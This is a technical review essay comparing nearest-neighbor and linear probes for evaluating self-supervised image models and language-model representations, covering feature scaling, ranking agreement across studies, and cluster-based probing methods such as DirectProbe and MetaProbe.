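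Cosine and Euclidean distance should often pick similar neighbors when the probe uses a vision transformer's class token, because layer normalization makes the vectors roughly equal in length. The network's learned feature scales can weaken this effect if a few are very large. Averaging patch vectors also makes lengths less equal. The average of patches that point in different directions is shorter than the average of similar ones, so an image of a busy street usually has a shorter vector than an image of a clear sky. This difference in length affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity, so Euclidean distance partly measures how much the images differ in variety.

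"Weighted kNN" can refer to different formulas. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) uses the exponential weights described earlier, with a temperature of 0.07. Lehner and colleagues cite the protocol of Wu and colleagues but describe the weight as the cosine similarity. For neighbors with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the first formula gives the closer neighbor 4.2 times as much weight, while the second gives it only 1.1 times as much.

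A temperature of 0.07 does not suit every network equally, even with the same formula. If all the representations share a large common component, their similarities may all lie between 0.98 and 1. The closest neighbor then gets at most 1.33 times the weight of the farthest, which is close to an unweighted vote. Subtracting the mean spreads the similarities out. Choosing the temperature separately for each model and dataset, as Fuller and colleagues did, can also make the weights differ more.

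### The number of neighbors and labels

On ImageNet, the value of k matters little. Lee and colleagues tried k = 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on all their models except MAE, and each model's accuracy varied by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Every model did best with 10 or 20. However, ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so even 100 neighbors can all come from the correct class. Fuller and colleagues tested 10,450 classes with only ten labeled images each, where at least half of the neighbors would belong to the wrong class with k = 20.

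The number of labels has a much larger effect on linear probes. Lehner and colleagues report these accuracies for MSN's base model, whose features stay frozen throughout:

| Labeled images per class | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 2 | 58.9% |
| 5 | 65.5% |
| about 13 | 69.5% |
| about 1,300 | 77.7% |

Vanyan and colleagues compared both probes with 36, 72 and 144 labeled street scenes and found that the number of labeled scenes affected the linear probe more. A neighbor probe may therefore score close to a linear one in a small study but fall behind when more labels are available.

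### Which vector, and from what image

The same public MAE checkpoint has a neighbor accuracy of 27.3% in Lee and colleagues' study and 50.0% in Lehner and colleagues'. Lehner and colleagues report the best value of k for each network, but k changed the scores of other models by less than two points. A more likely cause is that they averaged the patch vectors for base-size networks instead of using the class token. MAE trains the class token only indirectly, because the decoder receives the token as an input but the loss applies only to the decoder's predictions for the hidden patches.

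The class token sometimes scores higher than the patch average, and which one does better can depend on feature scale. Vanyan and colleagues tested Scale-MAE, a version of MAE for satellite images whose training gives the class token a meaningful role. With a nearest-neighbor probe, the class token beat the patch average. After they removed the 200 features with the highest variance, the patch average did better at almost every image resolution on two datasets. Removing these features from the class token made little difference to its scores.

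For linear probes on contrastively tuned MAEs, the choice of vector matters less. Lehner and colleagues tried joining the class tokens of the last two, four or six layers, and joining the last class token to the patch average. None of these changed accuracy by more than 1.4 points compared with the last layer's usual vector.

Image size can affect the scores more than any of these choices. Vanyan and colleagues normally cut each street scene into tiles and resized them to the networks' training resolution. When they used full scenes instead, MAE's linear score fell from 0.375 to 0.176, but DINO's only from 0.383 to 0.340. Someone who tested only full scenes would conclude that DINO's features are about twice as good for this task, although the two models score almost the same on tiles.

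### What a fair comparison has to report

A paper that uses probes to compare networks should name the layer, the token or pooling method and the image size, and describe any rescaling of the features. The means and variances for standardization should come from the training images only. For a nearest-neighbor probe, readers also need k, the distance measure, the exact voting formula and the number of stored examples per class. For a linear probe, they need the optimizer, batch size, number of epochs, penalty and every learning rate tried. If the best rate is the highest or lowest on the list, the search was too narrow. Reporting whether the training loss had stopped falling also helps, because the score of a probe that is still improving may depend more on the training settings than on the features.

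Every network needs the same search over settings, using labels that are not used for the final score. Fuller and colleagues tuned k and the temperature on the evaluation images and reported the better of two vectors for each dataset. This adds little bias on ImageNet but can add more on small datasets. *LocaLeJEPA* uses one random seed for its linear probes and, for most of its ImageNet results, a single pretraining run, so small differences between its models could be due to chance.

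A paper that compares the two probes should give both the same preprocessing. *LocaLeJEPA* standardizes the features for its linear probe but only scales each vector to length one for its neighbor probe, which may account for some of the gap between them. The simplest solution is to run each probe on both raw and standardized features and report all four scores. Lee and colleagues provide three of them for MAE on ImageNet. The neighbor probe scores 27.3% on raw features, and the linear probe with the DINO recipe scores 32.3% on raw features and 67.4% on standardized ones. The fourth score, for neighbors on standardized features, would show how much of MAE's low neighbor score is due to scale alone.

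## Do the two probes rank self-supervised models alike?

Across a wide range of models, the two probes give almost the same ranking. Marks and colleagues compared 26 self-supervised models on ImageNet and, after standardizing the features, found a rank correlation of 0.99 between the probes. The probes more often rank two models differently when the models are close in quality, and papers that introduce new methods mostly compare models this close.

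### How neighbor scores became common

A self-supervised network makes no class predictions to score, and training losses can't be compared across methods, because one method's loss may measure errors in reconstructed pixels and another's the distance between two views of an image. Researchers want to know how useful the representations will be for later tasks, but they can't test every task, so probe accuracy on ImageNet became a common substitute.

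Researchers usually chose linear probes and were slow to adopt the neighbor probe that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2018. Marks and colleagues list the classification tests in 23 papers on self-supervised methods from 2016 to 2024. They count 18 papers that used a linear probe on the pretraining dataset, six that used a neighbor probe on it, and none that used a neighbor probe on any other dataset.

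DINO, from one of the six papers (2021), did unusually well on the neighbor probe. With a small vision transformer (ViT-S), its ImageNet accuracy was 74.5% on the neighbor probe and 77.0% on the linear probe, a gap of 2.5 points. Three earlier methods on the same network had gaps of five to eight points, according to scores collected in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (De Plaen, Jha and colleagues, 2026).

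### The same order from very different scores

Marks and colleagues studied 26 models pretrained on ImageNet, each either a ResNet-50 or a base-size vision transformer (ViT-B). They measured each model's ImageNet accuracy in five ways: with a neighbor probe, with a linear probe, and after fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labeled images. They used the same typical settings for every model, which makes the models easier to compare but means some scores are lower than in the original papers.

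To compare two tests, Marks and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the n models by each test and takes the difference dᵢ between model i's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The nearest-neighbor and linear probes ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other tests, with an average correlation of 0.79.

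Spearman's correlation ignores the size of the differences between models. Three of the ResNet-50 models show how much it can leave out. Jigsaw learns by putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order. SimCLR and MoCo v2 are contrastive methods, which learn to match two views of the same image and tell them apart from views of other images. The probe scores here are for standardized features:

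| Model | Neighbors | Linear | Fine-tuned, 10% of labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 12.4% | 32.5% | 50.9% | 72.2% |
| SimCLR | 57.2% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 58.7% | 70.4% | 61.6% | 75.0% |

Both probes rank the three models in the same order, although the gap between the probes is 20 points for Jigsaw and 11 to 12 for the other two. Similarly, MAE can have a far larger gap than other models without changing its rank.

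Two rankings can also have a correlation of 0.99 despite many small disagreements. If we pair up the 26 models by rank (first with second, third with fourth and so on) and swap the two models in every pair, every model's rank changes, but the correlation is still 0.991. The study's result is therefore little evidence of whether the probes rank two models with similar scores in the same order.

The correlation is also high partly because the models vary so widely. Neighbor accuracy ranges from 12% for Jigsaw to 76% for the best ViT-B, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two the same way.

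### Predicting results on other datasets

Marks and colleagues then tested the models on eleven other datasets. These include Caltech-256 (everyday objects), CUB (bird species), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-D, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as sketches and paintings. On each dataset they measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbor probe, a linear probe and full fine-tuning.

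The ImageNet rankings from the linear probe and the neighbor probe had average correlations of 0.85 and 0.84, respectively, with the rankings on the other datasets. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.85 means that a model typically moves about four places between rankings. These averages favor probes as predictors, because two of the three outcomes the probes predict are themselves probe scores.

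Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels best predicted fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. Marks and colleagues suggest two reasons. The other datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as few training steps as fine-tuning on a small part of ImageNet. The probes also used standardized features, while fine-tuning did not.

MoCo v2 beats SimCLR on ImageNet with both probes and with full fine-tuning, but trails by 4.2 points when fine-tuned on only 10% of the labels. SimCLR also leads after fine-tuning on Pascal VOC, by 87.2% to 79.5%, and on the bird dataset CUB, by 63.2% to 55.3%. With a linear probe on CUB, however, MoCo v2 leads by 45.6% to 37.1%, so the better model for classifying these birds depends on whether the network is fine-tuned or stays frozen. Feature scale explains part of the difference between the models. When Marks and colleagues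 standardized the features during fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet, SimCLR's lead shrank to 2.7 points.

Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a poor predictor even of fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. The correlation was 0.73 for datasets with new categories and 0.61 for those with new styles, and both probes had higher correlations. One likely reason is that training on all 1.28 million labeled images removes most of the differences between models. Jigsaw is 46 points behind MoCo v2 on the nearest-neighbor probe but less than three points behind after full fine-tuning, so small random effects can change how the models rank.

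On datasets with new categories, neighbor accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the ImageNet neighbor ranking and 0.95 with the linear ranking, compared with 0.62 for full fine-tuning. Whether the new categories were broad or as narrow as bird species made no notable difference. Every test was less predictive on datasets with new styles.

Even a good prediction of how models rank gives little information about their accuracy. With a linear probe, MoCo v2 leads SimCLR by 2.3 points on ImageNet and 8.5 points on CUB, and both models score at least 24 points lower on CUB than on ImageNet.

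Models that learn by reconstructing images, such as MAE, often do much better after fine-tuning than their linear-probe scores suggest. Some researchers concluded that these models learn powerful but nonlinear features, so they skipped linear probes and evaluated the models only by fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the vision transformer, because DINO and MoCo v3, which do not reconstruct images, shift toward it too when a ViT-B replaces a ResNet-50. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because only these two methods were available with both networks.

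### Rankings of close competitors

De Plaen and colleagues introduced MULAN, a method based on BYOL. BYOL trains one copy of a network, with a small extra network called a predictor, to predict another copy's output for a different view of the same image. Adding small crops as extra views helps many other methods, but it made BYOL's training unstable. MULAN gives each type of view its own predictor, which solves this problem, and adds views with a region masked out. The paper compares MULAN with earlier ResNet-50 models on ImageNet:

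| Method | Neighbors | Linear | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 60.7% | 69.3% | 8.6 |
| MoCo v2 | 61.9% | 71.1% | 9.2 |
| SwAV | 65.7% | 75.3% | 9.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 66.0% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| DINO | 67.5% | 75.3% | 7.8 |
| BYOL | 68.0% | 74.3% | 6.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 68.9% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| ReLIC v2 | 70.5% | 77.1% | 6.6 |
| MULAN | 70.9% | 76.7% | 5.8 |

The rank correlation between the two probes' scores is 0.79, well below 0.99. SwAV ranks seventh of nine on the nearest-neighbor probe but ties for third on the linear probe. ReLIC v2 leads on one probe and MULAN on the other, each by 0.4 points.

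Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in procedure, because the table combines scores from several sources. Its nearest-neighbor scores for SimCLR and MoCo v2 are more than three points higher than those Marks and colleagues measured, and many adjacent rows differ by less than that. The models in the table are also more alike than those in the larger study, so small changes affect the order more.

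With the larger ViT-B, DINO and MULAN score nearly the same on the linear probe (78.2% and 78.3%), but DINO leads by 76.1% to 74.2% on the nearest-neighbor probe. That 1.9-point gap is too large to come from the choice of validation images alone, because with 50,000 images the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 0.2 points.

The probes agree better when researchers change one method and keep everything else the same. De Plaen and colleagues trained five versions of BYOL for 200 epochs with different views of each image:

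| Views per image | Neighbors | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 large crops | 63.1% | 70.7% |
| 4 large crops | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| 2 large crops, 2 masked views | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| 2 large crops, 4 small crops | 69.5% | 74.7% |
| 2 large crops, 2 small crops, 1 masked view | 69.9% | 75.6% |

Both probes rank the models in the same order, and the neighbor scores improve by more in total. But the choice of probe can affect whether a method appears to save training time. After 200 epochs, MoCo v3 with small crops and separate predictors scored 75.2% with a linear probe, higher than the 74.6% the original MoCo v3 reached after 1,000. With the neighbor probe it scored 68.7%, just below the original's 68.9%.

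### Small differences between satellite models

*Less Is More* studies which satellite images are worth using for pretraining. Its method, GeoSelect, keeps images that differ from one another and have varied content. The paper compares GeoSelect with random selection, selection that favors built-up areas, and SemDeDup, which removes near-duplicates. It pretrains each model from scratch on one selection, then tests it on five classification tasks.

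*Less Is More* reports that the two probes largely agree. With both DINOv2 and LeJEPA training, all three selections of 10% of a global archive gave better average results than the full archive on either probe. The ranking of the selections sometimes differed between probes. With LeJEPA, preferring built-up areas raised linear accuracy by 2.4 points and SemDeDup raised it by 1.2, but the nearest-neighbor gains were 3.0 and 3.2. In a test on radar images, choosing the pretraining data by their matching optical images raised the linear score by 0.7 points and lowered the nearest-neighbor score by 0.5.

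On a second archive, which covers only the United States, the average scores gave almost unrelated rankings:

| Pretraining images | Neighbors | Linear | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 61.9% | 69.0% | 51.1 |
| Random 1% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 50.4 |
| Most built-up 1% | 63.1% | 69.1% | 48.5 |
| SemDeDup 1% | 62.5% | 69.4% | 50.2 |
| GeoSelect 1% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 51.3 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.10, and GeoSelect ranks first with the nearest-neighbor probe but second to last with the linear probe. However, all five linear scores are within 0.6 points of each other. Pretraining takes too much compute to repeat many times, and the paper advises caution about small differences. Much of the linear ranking may therefore be due to chance.

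*Less Is More* suggests that GeoSelect's neighbor score reflects neighborhoods where more images share a class. But most of its 1.4-point advantage over the full archive comes from one task, ForestNet, where it gained 6.1 points, compared with an average of 0.2 on the other four tasks. ForestNet results were also inconsistent on the global archive. With LeJEPA training, GeoSelect gained 8.5 points on ForestNet with neighbors and 1.4 with a linear probe, while with DINOv2 training it gained 2.7 and 4.7. A few more tasks like ForestNet could easily change the average ranking.

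### One probe can also give several rankings

The linear probe's ranking of models can change with the number of labels or the initial weights used for pretraining. Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared eight self-supervised methods on eleven medical image datasets, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope images. They started pretraining from either random or ImageNet-trained weights, and fitted linear classifiers with 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels.

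With random starting weights, MoCo v3 had the highest accuracy on five of the eleven datasets, and DINO and BYOL were among the weakest methods. Starting from ImageNet weights made DINO and BYOL competitive. With those weights, DINO did best when labels were scarce, but BYOL was slightly ahead when all labels were available.

Scarce labels also hurt some methods much more than others. On one set of abdominal CT images, Bundele and colleagues found that reducing the labels to 1% lowered accuracy by 11.5 points for a SimCLR ResNet-50 and by 23.9 points for a DINO ResNet-50. When the two probes rank a pair of models differently, it is therefore worth checking whether the linear probe gives the same ranking at other label counts.

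Small test sets add more uncertainty. The breast ultrasound dataset has only 156 test images, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is about three percentage points. With so few images, the ranking of eight methods can change a lot by chance with either probe.

### Does a shared similarity measure favor some models?

Many self-supervised methods train a network to give two views of the same image a high cosine similarity, so a neighbor probe that also uses cosine similarity may favor these models over models trained in other ways. Wu and colleagues saw the match between training and testing as an advantage, but it could make comparisons unfair.

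In most current methods, the training loss only partly matches the nearest-neighbor probe. Wu and colleagues searched for neighbors among the same 128-dimensional vectors that their loss compared. Later methods usually apply the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, and discard that head before probing. A network can also do well at matching two views of one photograph, which the loss measures, but badly at placing different photographs of the same class close together, which the probe measures.

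The ResNet-50 scores give little sign that the neighbor probe favors methods that compare views. SimCLR and MoCo v2 train directly on the similarity between images, so such a bias should make their neighbor scores unusually high for their linear scores. Instead, their neighbor scores trail their linear scores by 8.6 and 9.2 points, which are among the largest gaps in the table. Barlow Twins has a smaller gap, 7.2 points, although its loss instead makes each feature correlate with itself across two views and not with the other features. The gap also varies with architecture. DINO's is 7.8 points with a ResNet-50 and 2.1 with a ViT-B.

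Methods that do not compare views usually have much larger gaps. In the study by Marks and colleagues, Jigsaw's neighbor accuracy is 38% of its linear accuracy, compared with 84% for SimCLR. In figures collected by De Plaen and colleagues, the ratio is 40% for MAE and 28% for SimMIM, both reconstruction methods. These models differ from SimCLR in many ways, so we cannot conclude from these ratios alone that the similarity measure causes the larger gaps. Feature scale accounts for part of MAE's gap. On satellite images, MAE's gap was close to those of DINOv2 and LeJEPA.

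The best evidence comes from comparing one network before and after a change in its training. When Lehner and colleagues tuned a large MAE to match views of images, its neighbor accuracy rose almost four times as much as its linear accuracy. This does not show that cosine similarity itself gives an advantage, because bringing images of the same class together should help with other distance measures too. Nicollier and colleagues' results are evidence against a large advantage from cosine similarity. Their spherical network had the same neighbor accuracy on ImageNet as their Gaussian one, even though only the angles between vectors matter on a sphere.

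A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with cosine similarity in the loss and once with another measure, and then run neighbor probes on each network with both measures. If it helps for the probe and the loss to share a measure, each network should do relatively better with the measure used in its training. No one seems to have published this experiment.

Whether a higher neighbor score is misleading also depends on the intended use. Grouping images of the same class together helps when searching a collection for similar images, but the neighbor score can overstate the benefit for a linear classifier trained on many labels, as it does for the tuned MAE.

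### Monitoring training and choosing models

Neighbor accuracy is convenient for tracking a pretraining run because it doesn't require training a classifier or choosing a learning rate. Researchers can compute it every few epochs using a set of labeled images. This set can be a small sample of the training data, as long as it stays the same throughout the run, since fewer stored examples usually mean lower accuracy.

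This kind of check can reveal a failed run early. De Plaen and colleagues trained BYOL with masking as the only change to the images. Its linear-probe accuracy was 46.8% when they masked one of the two views, but only 3.4% when they masked both. In the worst kind of failure, called collapse, a network gives every image nearly the same representation, so the nearest neighbors are almost arbitrary and neighbor accuracy falls toward chance.

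Choosing between finished models by neighbor accuracy is riskier, because the model with the highest neighbor accuracy may not be the best one for the task. In the satellite results above, the model pretrained on built-up areas beat the full-archive model by 1.2 points with a nearest-neighbor probe and 0.1 with a linear probe, but was 2.6 points worse at segmentation, and 8.2 points worse on one segmentation task. Similarly, MoCo v2 had higher ImageNet neighbor accuracy than SimCLR but was eight points worse after fine-tuning on birds.

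Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of a new method if its developers choose the pretraining settings by neighbor accuracy and then report the same score. For example, the advantage in neighbor accuracy that Fuller and colleagues found over MAE was much smaller on average than with the best settings. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of attempts. Bundele and colleagues tried the same grid of learning rates and weight decays for each method and kept the model with the best validation result on the task itself. *Less Is More* tests all its MAE models after 90 epochs, which avoids choosing between checkpoints.

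A reasonable compromise is to use neighbor accuracy to discard clearly failing runs, then choose among the rest with labeled validation data from the intended task. If the network will be fine-tuned, a short fine-tuning run on some of that data is a better guide than either probe.

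## What have the two probes found in language models?

In most published comparisons on language models, linear probes do at least as well as nearest-neighbor probes, and often several points better. But researchers have compared the two less often on language models than on images, and have usually tuned only k in the nearest-neighbor probe. Some of the most informative work uses methods that combine elements of both, measuring distances and also checking whether a flat boundary can separate the labels.

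### Clusters that a flat boundary can separate

In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) objected that a probe's score depends on the classifier as well as on the representation. On one task, predicting the semantic role of a preposition, they trained 21 classifiers ten times each from different starting weights. Accuracy varied most for a network with two hidden layers, from 64.3% to 72.2%. Logistic regression's accuracy varied by at most 0.66 points, or three of the 457 test examples, so the objection is weak when applied to linear probes.

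Their alternative, DirectProbe, groups the labeled examples instead of training a classifier:

1. Each example starts as its own cluster.
2. The method finds the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring between their centers, and tries to merge them.
3. It checks whether the convex hull of the merged cluster, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, overlaps the hull of any cluster with a different label. If it does, the method cancels the merge and does not try that pair again.
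4. It repeats this until no allowed merge is left.

Step 3 uses a linear program to check whether two hulls are separate. They are separate if some weights w and offset b make w·z + b at least 1 for every point z in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other. A linear probe can divide the two clusters without error under the same condition.

In the earlier example of four groups, where diagonally opposite groups share a label, DirectProbe would end with three clusters. It could join the two positive groups into one long diagonal cluster that touches neither negative group. The negative groups would then stay separate, because joining them would create a cluster that crosses the first. Having three clusters for two labels means that no line separates the labels.

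Zhou and Srikumar ran DirectProbe on five tasks: two kinds of preposition meaning, parts of speech, grammatical relations between words, and semantic relations between nouns. The representations came from ELMo and from the base and large versions of two transformer language models, BERT and RoBERTa. In 24 of the 25 combinations, the number of clusters equaled the number of labels. The exception was RoBERTa-large on parts of speech, which have 17 labels:

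| Representation | Clusters | Linear accuracy, training data | Best classifier, test data | Nearest cluster, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 17 | 100% | 94.11% | 93.59% |
| BERT-large | 17 | 100% | 89.54% | 87.69% |
| RoBERTa-base | 17 | 100% | 95.00% | 94.26% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,487 | 99.97% | 94.25% | 92.92% |
| ELMo | 17 | 100% | 95.08% | 94.93% |

### Is RoBERTa-large nonlinear?

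Zhou and Srikumar conclude from the 1,487 clusters that RoBERTa-large's representation is nonlinear for this task and that its best classifier is not linear. The first conclusion is true only in a strict sense. If flat boundaries can separate every pair of labels, no merge can cause an overlap, so DirectProbe must end with one cluster per label. Any extra cluster therefore proves that flat boundaries cannot perfectly separate the training data. But a linear classifier got all but five of the 16,860 training words right (99.97%).

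If the other 16,855 words form 17 separable groups, adding the five stray words requires at most 39 clusters, far fewer than 1,487. In 1,024 dimensions, we can draw a flat boundary through all five stray words at once. It cuts each group into at most two parts, neither of which contains a stray word. This gives at most 34 clusters, plus one for each stray word. The much higher count probably comes from the order of the merges. When a stray word merges early with others of its label, the resulting hull extends into another label's region and can block many later merges. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how nonlinear a representation is.

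The number of clusters doesn't predict which classifier works best either. A neural network was the best classifier of parts of speech on all five representations, including the four with 17 clusters. We can estimate its advantage over a linear probe by using the linear test scores from Zhou and Srikumar's later paper, which used the same part-of-speech data. The best network beat the linear probe by 0.8 points on RoBERTa-large and 0.6 on RoBERTa-base, so its advantage was nearly the same on both.

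Perfect separation can also mean very little when there are few examples. The preposition task has 4,282 training examples and 46 labels, so an average pair of labels has about 186 examples. Cover's count shows that a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can fit any labeling of so few points, so random labels would probably also have produced about 46 clusters. The result for parts of speech is more informative because an average pair of labels in that task has almost 2,000 examples. Even so, BERT-large's representations of the training words are perfectly separable, but the model scores almost five points below RoBERTa-large on new words.

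### Margins and nearest clusters

DirectProbe also measures the gap between clusters with different labels, defined as the width of the widest empty band around a flat boundary that separates them. Classifiers tend to confuse labels whose clusters are close together. For semantic relations, the 20 closest of the 45 label pairs accounted for 93% of the best classifier's errors. For grammatical relations, the 928 closest of the 1,081 pairs accounted for 99.97% of errors, but a group that large would contain most errors even if distance and errors were unrelated.

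Fine-tuning BERT-base widened the smallest gap on all five tasks and raised the best classifier's accuracy by two to four percentage points, but the two changes were not proportional. On one of the preposition tasks, the gap grew eightfold while accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, the smallest gain of the five. The gaps are raw Euclidean distances, so they may have grown partly because fine-tuning spread all the representations farther apart.

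DirectProbe classifies a new input by assigning it to the cluster with the nearest hull. This always beat a nearest-neighbor probe with k = 1. The earlier example with a badly scaled feature shows why this can happen. The query (1, 12) is closest to the negative example (−1, 10), so a probe with k = 1 gives the wrong label. But the query lies on the line between the positive examples (1, 0) and (1, 100), so its distance to the positive hull is zero, and its distance to the negative hull is 2. The hull gives the right label because it includes the space between examples, whereas a neighbor probe uses only the examples themselves. A larger k might have narrowed the difference, since one neighbor is the noisiest choice.

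Classifying by nearest cluster came within four points of the best classifier on parts of speech and both preposition tasks. It was four to six points behind on grammatical relations and five to nine points behind on semantic relations. The labels determine the shape of every cluster, so this method is closer to a trained classifier than a plain neighbor vote is, although Zhou and Srikumar call it a classifier without parameters.

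### Distances alone do not explain a classifier's decisions

In a later study, *METAPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) asked which geometric properties lead trained classifiers to choose one label over another. For each combination of dataset and representation, they trained 1,010 classifiers, ranging from linear ones to networks with two hidden layers. If 900 of them assign label A to a point, the point's target probability for A is 89%. MetaProbe is a linear model trained to predict these probabilities from geometry, without access to the correct label.

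For each of the ten DirectProbe clusters nearest to a point, MetaProbe uses three kinds of features. Some describe the cluster alone, such as its size. Others measure how far the point is from it. The third kind, merging features, describe what would happen if the point joined the cluster: whether the clusters would still be separable, and how much the widest-margin boundaries to competing clusters would move. For a boundary with weights W before the merge and W′ after it, the movement is

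‖W − W′‖₁ / (‖W‖₁ + ‖W′‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights. MetaProbe multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results, and combines the scores of clusters that share a label. It learned its weights from 20,000 artificial points per combination, each placed at random on the line between two training examples.

Closeness to a cluster's center had one of the largest positive weights, as one would expect from a neighbor probe. Movement of the boundary had the most negative weight. Classifiers therefore tend to reject a nearby cluster if accepting the point would move the boundary a lot, which cannot be detected from the distance to the nearest example.

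The merging features mattered more for some tasks than for others. When Zhou and Srikumar removed them, accuracy on semantic relations from the SemEval dataset fell by 8.4 points with the small transformer DistilBERT, compared with only 1.7 points when they removed the distance features. For recognizing scientific terms with ELMo, removing the distance features lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, while removing the merging features lowered it by 0.4. The merging features come from linear boundaries, so they may be useful partly because many of the classifiers that MetaProbe imitates draw similar boundaries.

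The paper also provides a direct comparison of linear and neighbor probes, which it used as baselines. These are the scores for the five datasets on which it tested whether MetaProbe transfers to new tasks:

| Task | Linear, ELMo | One neighbor, ELMo | Linear, DistilBERT | One neighbor, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific terms (SciERC) | 77.6% | 75.7% | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Relations in news (CoNLL04) | 96.5% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 87.7% |
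| Relations in science (SciERC) | 76.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% | 68.8% |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 76.3% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 71.5% |
| Air travel questions (ATIS) | 93.6% | 90.5% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

Including the ten comparisons on RoBERTa, the linear probe scores higher in 16 of 20, and its average lead over all 20 is 2.7 points. The neighbor probe's best result is on TREC-6, a set of questions classified by answer type. With RoBERTa-base, it scores 92.0% on this set, compared with 88.2% for the linear probe.

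The scores listed as nearest-neighbor may actually be nearest-cluster scores, at least for RoBERTa. Six of the RoBERTa scores cover tasks that also appear in the DirectProbe paper, and five of those match its nearest-cluster accuracies to within 0.01 points. If the scores are mislabeled, the real neighbor scores are lower, because nearest-cluster accuracy was always higher than nearest-neighbor accuracy in the DirectProbe paper, and the linear probe's lead is larger than it seems.

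### A test on 113 datasets

The broadest modern comparison comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a fair test, the researchers needed strong probes on the raw activations, so they tried five kinds: logistic regression, logistic regression on a limited number of principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees (XGBoost), and small neural networks.

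The study used 113 datasets with two classes each. Some concern facts, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and others concern the text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Each probe was trained on the last-token activations from at most 1,024 examples. Validation data were used to choose among ten settings for each method, which for the neighbor probe were values of k up to 100. The score was AUROC on at least 100 separate test examples.

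On the language model Gemma-2-9B, the raw-activation probes did best at layer 20, where logistic regression most often had the highest test score. Earlier results from street scenes suggested that a shortage of labels hurts linear probes more than neighbor probes, but logistic regression still led here with only 1,024 labels. With Gemma's 3,584 features, a linear probe can fit all of those labels exactly, so its performance on new data depends heavily on the penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues tried penalties over ten orders of magnitude.

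Logistic regression won most often, though not necessarily by much, and several aspects of the study favored it. The paper calls its collection "linear probing datasets", and many came from earlier work with linear probes, which may have selected for properties that such probes can find. The only setting the paper lists for the neighbor probe is k, so it did not search over distance measures or ways of rescaling the features, although these can change a neighbor probe's score severalfold.

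AUROC also puts small values of k at a disadvantage, because it measures how well a probe ranks the examples, and an unweighted vote among k neighbors has only k + 1 possible scores. With k = 1, every example gets a score of 0 or 1, and AUROC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a probe that is 90% accurate on each has an AUROC of 0.90. A probe with the same accuracy on each class but continuous, normally distributed scores would have an AUROC of 0.965. A larger k could partly reduce this disadvantage, but the neighbor probe would then have to use more distant examples.

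The ranking applies to balanced datasets with as many training examples as the study allowed. Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, but they did so to test whether adding autoencoder probes improved on the best of the five methods, and found no average gain. When they corrupted the training labels or moved to new kinds of prompts, they compared only logistic regression with an autoencoder probe. The study therefore doesn't show whether nearest-neighbor probes perform better or worse than linear probes after a change such as translating the prompts into French. Their replication on Llama-3.1-8B also focused on the autoencoders, not on the ranking of the other methods.

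Some of the datasets contain shortcuts that could raise any probe's score. In one, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, and the AI-written texts more often end in a period. A single autoencoder feature that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this dataset. On three sets of news articles, one feature that seems to track text length reached about 0.99.

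### Where in the network each measure rises

A linear probe's accuracy can improve layer by layer long before examples of the same class become neighbors. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) shows this in two image networks. In ResNet152, the linear probe's accuracy on 300 ImageNet classes rose almost steadily through the network. The share of an image's 30 nearest neighbors with the same class was still about 20% at layer 145, then rose to 50% at layer 148, 70% at layer 151 and 83% at the output.

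Doimo also grouped the images without using labels, by looking for density peaks, regions where points are more crowded than in their surroundings. The density at a point follows from the distance to its kth nearest neighbor:

ρ = k / (N·V)

N is the number of points and V is the volume of a ball that reaches to that neighbor. Doimo compared the resulting clusters with the classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The index rose even later than the neighbor score, from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.12 and 0.4 at the next two layers mentioned above. In a vision transformer, however, clusters began to match the classes several blocks before linear accuracy stopped rising.

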